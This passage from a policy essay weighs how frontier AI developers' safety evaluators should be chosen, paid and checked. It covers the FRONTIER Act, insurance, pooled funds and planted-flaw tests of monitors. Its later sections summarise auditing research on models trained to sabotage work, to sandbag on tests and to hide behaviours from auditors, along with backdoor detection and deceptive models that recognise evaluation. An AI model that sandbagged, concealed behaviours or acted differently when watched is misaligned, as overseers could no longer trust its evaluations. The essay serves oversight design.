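- At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommendations.
- Within seven more days, the IVO says whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.
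- If the IVO finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development or use.

On paper, this would fix much of what is wrong with current arrangements. The developer couldn't keep a finding from the government by withholding approval, as OpenAI could have done with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The IVO would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask the department to review it. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

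But the developer would still choose and pay the IVO. The department could revoke an IVO's licence, but the bill's section on verification doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose reports it dislikes with another licensed one. The department could restrict such replacements in its regulations.

| Measure | Is an assessment compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the monitor? | Who approves monitors? | Who can remove one? |
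|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | No licensing body | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Developer | The law sets requirements for auditors | Developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer | Government Operations Agency | Developer, or the agency by ending its approval |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Usually the developer | Consumer-protection department | Developer, or the department by ending its approval |
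| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Yes, for the largest developers | Developer | Commerce Department | Developer, or the department by revoking its licence |

### The case for licensed private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, who calls it a regulatory market. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe. It then licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve those outcomes, and developers have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has argued for a version he calls private governance and likens to bank supervision. Fathom turned the idea into model legislation.

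Supporters point out that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them. A rule that named a particular test would soon be useless, just as the Cybench hacking exercises were once models could solve nearly all of them. A licensed verifier could switch to a harder test the next day. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for requiring an assessment of whether a developer's framework is adequate instead of writing technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

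The law shouldn't specify tests, but Congress could avoid that by giving a public agency the same flexibility as private verifiers. The case for private verifiers therefore rests mostly on expertise and competition. Private organisations can pay experts more than the government can and hire them faster. Competition is a more doubtful advantage, because firms compete to please whoever chooses them.

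### Would developers hire their own referees?

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that IVOs could lose business by setting high standards, since developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them.

The fee matters less to a developer's choice of evaluator than the risk of delay. Suppose a developer can choose between two licensed IVOs, a careful one that charges $4 million and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a problem that would delay a model, and a lenient one that charges $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance. If a delay costs the developer $100 million, the careful IVO costs it $34 million on average and the lenient one $11 million. Even if the careful IVO worked for free, the developer would save $19 million on average by hiring the lenient one. Subsidising careful IVOs therefore wouldn't be enough if developers could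 still choose who assessed them.

The example assumes that most of the harm from a missed problem would fall on other people. A developer that expected to bear the harm itself would want the careful IVO. Some developers would choose it anyway because they care about safety or want to be believed, but a licensing system also has to work for those that wouldn't.

The FRONTIER Act tries to deter IVOs from being lenient. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a good enough remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report weaknesses in writing. But the threat will be weak if such failures are rare, because an IVO could approve poor safeguards for ten years without a catastrophe and keep its licence.

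The legal standard would also be hard to enforce. The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree about that by a factor of a hundred, so a lenient judgement would be easy to defend. In Gujarat, by contrast, an engineer could check the auditors' work by repeating their measurements.

The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious injury. Without some protection, a nonprofit like METR could hardly take the work, since one claim could bankrupt it. But the bill would protect even an IVO that had been careless. A cap on damages would keep small organisations solvent while still giving them a financial reason to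 be careful.

### What happened when fund managers had to vote carefully

In 2003 the SEC tried to make fund managers take voting more seriously. It required mutual funds to publish their votes, and managers who voted clients' shares to adopt written policies for voting them in the clients' interest. It also said that a manager with a conflict of interest could show that it had acted properly by following a preset policy based on an independent third party's recommendations, though it didn't require anyone to buy such advice. The next year, SEC staff said that a proxy advisor could count as independent even if it also sold services to the companies it judged.

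Managers could now study thousands of votes themselves or buy recommendations that also served as proof of compliance. Many bought the recommendations, and since they needed something the SEC would accept, they had little reason to pay extra for better research. In 2014, SEC staff said that managers didn't have to vote on everything but did have to oversee their advisors. The staff withdrew the earlier guidance in 2018. By then, nearly a quarter of ISS's customers were following its advice on almost every item.

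The rule wasn't the only cause. ISS had been in business since 1985, and funds were buying shares in more companies every year. But Gujarat's old audit system failed in the same way, because plants that had to file audits bought cheap ones. Requiring an assessment creates demand for the cheapest one the authorities will accept, so the requirement's value depends on which assessments they reject.

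Illinois could have this problem in 2028. Its law calls for audits that follow generally accepted standards, but hardly any exist yet for AI auditing. If the state accepts a review of whether the right documents exist, developers can meet their duty without anyone testing a safeguard. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk, because a developer can pass more easily by promising less in its framework. The bill limits this risk by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

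### Mandates also pay for expertise

The case for mandates is that evaluators need steady customers. If ten developers each had to spend $5 million a year on outside assessment, the field would receive $50 million a year that didn't depend on a few donors. With that income, evaluators could train people, write new tests and hire specialists in subjects that donors neglect.

Company audits developed partly in this way. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts independently audited, and the resulting demand for audits helped support a large profession with its own examinations and technical standards. Those auditors have missed some enormous frauds, including Enron's, but few investors would prefer unaudited accounts. Proxy advisors also did some good after 2003 by supplying facts to funds that would otherwise have voted without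 them.

A mandate can therefore produce a good profession or a mere formality, and timing may affect which. When a duty begins before there are enough qualified people, the work goes to whoever can supply staff quickly, probably large consulting firms that already sell to developers. Illinois's wait of about eighteen months helps if someone uses it to train evaluators and agree on standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for a client. The Act would also let an IVO subcontract specialised work, so a small group like SecureBio could test for biological risks without assessing a whole company.

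### Who else could choose the monitor?

**Compulsory insurance** is AI Frontiers' preferred alternative. A developer would have to insure itself against the harm its models cause, so the insurer would lose money by trusting a bad evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie cite an early example from Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now inspects products ranging from cars to medical devices.

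Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and a hidden flaw raises the chance of a full claim by two percentage points. The flaw adds $20 million to the insurer's expected losses, so the insurer has good reason to pay for a thorough evaluation. But the insurer would lose $1 billion whether a disaster did $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no more reason to prevent the larger one. Insurers could learn which boilers were dangerous because boilers exploded often. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that one event could affect many countries at once. Insurance would probably work best for frequent, limited harms such as fraud and leaked data, once the law made clear when a developer was liable.

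**Pooled funding** separates developers from the evaluators they pay for. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimated in 2025 that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. Amazon's contribution for 2026 would be about $110 million if all its planned capital spending counted as spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors so that none worked with one company for too long.

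The fund would have plenty of money, but its independence would depend on who appointed its managers and whether companies could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, so the industry would have a lot of influence at the start. A voluntary fund would also be open to the free-riding that Olson described, because a developer could benefit from greater public trust in AI without contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent free-riding and stop companies from withdrawing their money after a bad report.

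*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators because those who return to the same company can become too familiar with it. But a new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and in a subject like scheming there may be hardly any other evaluators to bring in.

**Assignment by a regulator** would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. It was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, where there were enough audit firms to assign at random. But only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and several have ties to particular companies. A regulator would often have to match evaluators to companies case by case, which takes expertise and gives the regulator a chance to favour its friends. Developers would also object to giving secrets to people they hadn't chosen. They could reasonably ask to be able to reject an evaluator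 on security grounds, as long as someone else decided whether the grounds were real.

**Public auditors** would work for the state, as bank supervisors do. Developers couldn't choose, pay or dismiss them, and the law could give them the power to demand records. The main difficulty is that governments pay less than AI companies and may lose interest or protect their own country's developers. A mix of public and private evaluators would be harder for any one government or company to silence.

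For the largest developers, the best of these options is probably a compulsory levy, with a regulator assigning each developer a licensed evaluator and public auditors repeating some of the work. This keeps the flexibility and expertise that supporters of IVOs want, but stops developers from choosing their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't need much rewriting to set this up, because it already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them and lets the Commerce Department order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings.

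Getting such a change through Congress would be harder. In 2010, after the failures of the credit rating agencies, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign agencies to complex debt products, so that sellers could no longer choose their own. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never introduced it. Sellers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their products.

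## How can the monitors themselves be checked?

Even if a regulator assigned evaluators to developers and paid them from a levy, someone would still have to check that the evaluators had done the work. The regulator could hire a second organisation to do this, but would then need to know whether that organisation was doing its job. However many checkers are added, nobody checks the last one, and if it neglects its work, those below it have less reason to do theirs. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because if each checker cost a tenth as much as the one below it, even an endless chain of them would add only 11 per cent to the bill.

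In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed ending the regress of monitors checking monitors by making the monitor the owner, who loses money if the work goes badly. But an owner who both reports on the workers and pays them can save money by falsely reporting that they did nothing. Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) presents a solution in which the monitor remains an employee.

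### Paying a monitor to find what you hid

In Rahman's 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. She is too busy to count it herself. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the counting and say that all is well. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking, and a bonus for finding none has the same defect. Rahman's contract works like this:

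1. On some nights, Ann secretly takes money from the till.
2. Bob reports whether the cash matches the bills.
3. If Ann took money, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. If she didn't, she pays him only if he reports none.

Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

A monitor could still guess instead of checking, so the payments have to be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Let c be the cost of a proper check and r the share of checks in which the employer plants a problem. Under Rahman's formula, the monitor gets c/r for reporting a planted problem and c/(1 − r) for correctly reporting none. Suppose an inspection of an AI model costs an evaluator $100,000, and a regulator plants a flaw in one model in ten. The evaluator would get $1 million for reporting a planted flaw and about $111,000 for a correct all-clear. Always answering "no flaw" or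 always answering "flaw" without inspecting would earn it $100,000 on average. Inspecting would earn $200,000, or $100,000 after costs. Inspecting and guessing are therefore equally profitable at these payments, and raising both payments makes inspecting more profitable. If both rise by a tenth, the evaluator makes $120,000 after costs by inspecting and $110,000 by guessing.

If the regulator planted a flaw in only one model in a hundred, the larger payment would have to be $10 million. The contract also assumes that the regulator planted every flaw. Evaluators will find others, and a regulator should pay for those too once someone has confirmed them.

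The regress stops because Ann never has to count the till, so nobody has to check her counting. She knows the right answer on the nights she took money because she created it. She only has to keep her promise to pay. Rahman also proves that some lapses by the monitor don't matter. Bob's reports expose a thief just as well if he departs from his instructions in ways that never change the pattern of his reports, whatever the other staff do.

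Many organisations already test their monitors with staged cases. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on the screens that baggage inspectors watch. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers handed them in.

Rahman acknowledges that the contract fails if the monitor learns what the employer has planted. In his fuller version, the employer secretly asks a worker to shirk, and the worker could tell the monitor. He also shows that the worker can't run the scheme, because a worker who had to pay the monitor for catching planted violations would save money by not planting them. An AI developer that ran the tests of its own evaluators would have the same incentive. It could also plant an easily found flaw for an evaluator it liked and a nearly undetectable one for an evaluator it wanted to discredit. A public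 body would therefore have to choose the flaws, but it would probably need some of the developer's engineers to install them, and any of those engineers could leak the secret.

### Experts who check one another

Planting a flaw requires someone who knows the answer. In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) studies how an employer can check experts' work without such a person. The employer hires several experts to investigate the same question separately and pays them only if all their reports match. An expert who expects the others to report the truth has a good reason to find it out. The US National Science Foundation tried a related method in 2013. Grant applicants ranked one another's proposals, and the foundation adjusted the ranking of each applicant's own proposal according to how well their judgements matched the group's.

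In Azrieli's example, two experts must say whether something is black or white, and the two colours are equally likely. Each expert can do enough work to be right three times in four, at a cost of 0.625. Each receives 10 if their answers match. Honest experts' answers match 62.5 per cent of the time, so each makes 5.625 on average after costs. If they arrange to always say "black", each makes 10 without doing any work.

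Azrieli proposes adding a third possible answer, which lets one expert bet that the other will say "black" and lets the other bet that the first will say "white". An agreement always to give the same answer then won't hold, because one of the two can make slightly more by betting on that answer. The most they can make without working falls to about 5 each, less than they make honestly. But doing nothing remains a stable outcome under any such payment scheme, because if one expert ignores the evidence, studying it won't help the other to match their answer.

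People find these outcomes easily. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with more than 3,000 people recruited online. In most of the games, three or four players each received one of two types of sweet at random and reported which it was. Their pay depended on the others' reports. Under one payment rule, players in a group that always named the same sweet could make $1.20 or $1.50 each, compared with $0.91 for telling the truth. The players couldn't talk to each other, but when coordination paid better than honesty, most learned within a few rounds to coordinate on an answer unrelated to their sweets. When the researchers made coordination less profitable, players stopped doing it but still didn't become truthful. Most players whose pay didn't depend on matching told the truth throughout. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a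 review of such schemes, concludes that in this sense the payments made things worse.

The experiment can't show that evaluators would work just as hard without an incentive, because looking at a sweet takes no effort and evaluating a model takes weeks. But AI evaluators know each other much better than strangers online do, and "we found no serious problem" is an obvious answer for them to settle on.

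Paying for agreement would be a mistake even if evaluators never colluded. Two teams that used the same inadequate test would both miss a flaw and both get paid, while a team that found something the others had missed would lose its fee. Agreement is weak evidence when it comes from a shared source, as with the correlated errors of investors who follow one advisor. It makes more sense to pay each team for its work, compare the reports and have someone investigate the differences. Azrieli's results do support using a few good teams. He finds that spreading a given amount of effort over many experts can cost more and reveal less, and in one of his numerical examples, hiring more than six is never worthwhile.

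### Exercises with planted flaws

Researchers have planted flaws in AI models several times to test auditing methods. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman, who reviews such transcripts in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts but left it out when it summarised thousands of them.

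The sabotaging models were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. There were also only three of them, and an auditor that catches only half of all such models would still catch all three one time in eight.

*Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a harder test by the UK AI Security Institute. One team at the institute trained five models: two that did badly on purpose in certain tests, and three decoys. Some models also had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team tried to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. It classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models further, according to the summary *Auditing Games for Sandbagging Paper*.

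Such a test needs decoys, because a team could otherwise score full marks by accusing every model. The scorers also need proof that each planted flaw is real. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) required each underperforming model to do at least ten percentage points better on some test when given a secret password.

The second team did find that training a model on a single correct example restored its full performance every time. But the same training also improved the decoys, so it could remove the problem without revealing which models had it. Outside evaluators also often lack the access needed to train a model this way.

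*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It uses 56 versions of a model that anyone can download, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped little with models that had learned from demonstrations, especially after tougher training against confessing. Scores on planted flaws therefore depend heavily on how the flaws were planted, and real flaws may not resemble any of them.

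The longest-running exercise was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It invited research teams to build detectors for *backdoors*, hidden instructions that make a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard, and the organisers ran the detectors on models that they had kept from the teams. As in Rahman's contract, the people searching for the flaws didn't control the answers. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a method that works on image recognition often fails on language, and that traditional detection isn't feasible for today's large language models.

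TrojAI also found flaws that nobody had planted. Some models had learned bad shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much like a deliberate backdoor. A scorer who treated every unexpected report as a false alarm would sometimes penalise an evaluator for reporting a real flaw.

All four exercises measured whether people could find a flaw when they knew they were being tested. Rahman's problem was whether a monitor bothers to look, which only a secret test can reveal. None of them tested an outside evaluator such as METR on what it believed was a real job.

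Rahman observes that the violation planted in a secret test can be harmless, and suggests asking a worker to change the colour of his socks. A regulator therefore wouldn't need to use a dangerous model. It could arrange for a developer's records to include a false entry showing that someone had switched off an alarm, then see whether the embedded evaluators reported it. This would be a cheap way to test whether they read the records, but not whether they could recognise a deceptive model.

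### Estimating what two teams have missed

Two evaluators who examine the same model separately can estimate how much they have both missed, without anyone planting anything. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. Together they have found 25. The second evaluator found half of the first one's 20. If the two searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the flaws, so its own 15 imply a total of 30:

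20 × 15 / 10 = 30

So about 5 flaws remain unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

If the evaluators use similar tests, they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 60 flaws, and two evaluators find 20 and 15 of them. If their searches are independent, they will have about 5 flaws in common, and the formula will give the correct total of 60. If similar tests raise the overlap to 10, the estimate falls to 30. The evaluators will have found 25 different flaws and will think that 5 remain, when the real number is 35.

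Different evaluators are likely to look for the same flaws. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more systematic way for people to probe language models for faults, warns that testers tend to gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. There may also be flaws that no team finds, however many teams look. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could go undetected if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

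Two teams would catch more flaws between them if they used different methods. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator access to summaries of another automated auditor's conversations with the models, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The teams should still look for the same types of flaw. If one studied only biology and the other only cybersecurity, their findings would barely overlap, and the formula would give a total that was far too high.

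The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 8 flaws in common instead of 10, the estimated number of flaws not yet found doubles to about 10, and with 12 it drops to 2. Someone has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, and that decision could change the estimate more than another month of testing would. The estimate is best treated as a rough minimum, and it doesn't measure how serious the missing flaws are.

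### Repeating the work and publishing the differences

Repeat measurements were part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, and government institutes have tried something similar with AI. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The three institutes shared their code, went through the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how long it let those answers be. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the other two.

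On a reading test, the American score was almost ten points higher than the British one because the Americans had spent more time writing instructions that helped the model do well. Neither score was a mistake. A reader who saw only one would not have known how much it depended on the instructions. Publishing both scores and the reason they differed was more informative than publishing an average would have been.

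Rechecking results can also expose faults in shared tools. In the institutes' third joint test, people re-marked answers that two AI models had already judged for safety. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge disagreed with the people in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and that the AI judges were usually more lenient. The institutes also found that software bugs had affected 13 to 40 per cent of the hacking tasks that the tested models failed, so the test may have understated those models' abilities.

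These institutes published their corrections, but nobody keeps a running public record of what each evaluator has missed. Such a record could start from flaws discovered after a model's release, through an incident or someone else's research. For each flaw, it would list who had examined the model beforehand and what they had concluded. It would also have to distinguish evaluators that looked for the flaw and found nothing from those that lacked the access to look. Otherwise, readers could blame evaluators who saw only the finished model for failing to predict the attack on Hugging Face.

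Counting only misses would push evaluators to raise the alarm about everything, so the record should include false alarms as well. False alarms will be easier to record for claims about security flaws than for warnings that a model might one day deceive its developer. It would take decades to build a record that could be used to judge evaluators on rare catastrophes.

### What stands in the way

The few people who can do these checks are also needed for the evaluations themselves. A second team qualified to look for scheming might have to leave its own assessment unfinished. Repeating only a random part of the work would help. If an assessment costs $5 million, redoing a fifth of it would cost about $1 million, plus the time the new team needs to learn the company's systems. The first team doesn't know which part the second will repeat, so it has a reason to do all of it carefully.

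Planted flaws also take continual work, because each is useful only until evaluators hear about it. Sheshadri and colleagues released all their models, which lets anyone practise on them but makes them useless for a surprise test. A body that ran secret tests would have to keep making new ones and delay publishing the details. Rapid AI development adds to the work, because an evaluator's good score on last year's models may mean little for this year's. It also means that a second team can't repeat an assessment fairly unless the developer has kept an exact copy of the model and the software around it.

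The need for developers' consent is the hardest of these limits to remove. Unless a law requires it, a developer can refuse to admit a second team or to let anyone plant a false entry in its records. It may have good reasons, since each extra person increases the risk of a leak, and a fake alarm could distract staff from a real one. Testing evaluators on downloadable models could begin without the developer's permission. A public institute could plant flaws in several of these models, mix in decoys and ask METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators to examine them all. The results would show how well each team finds flaws in a model, but not how well it works inside a company that controls what it sees.
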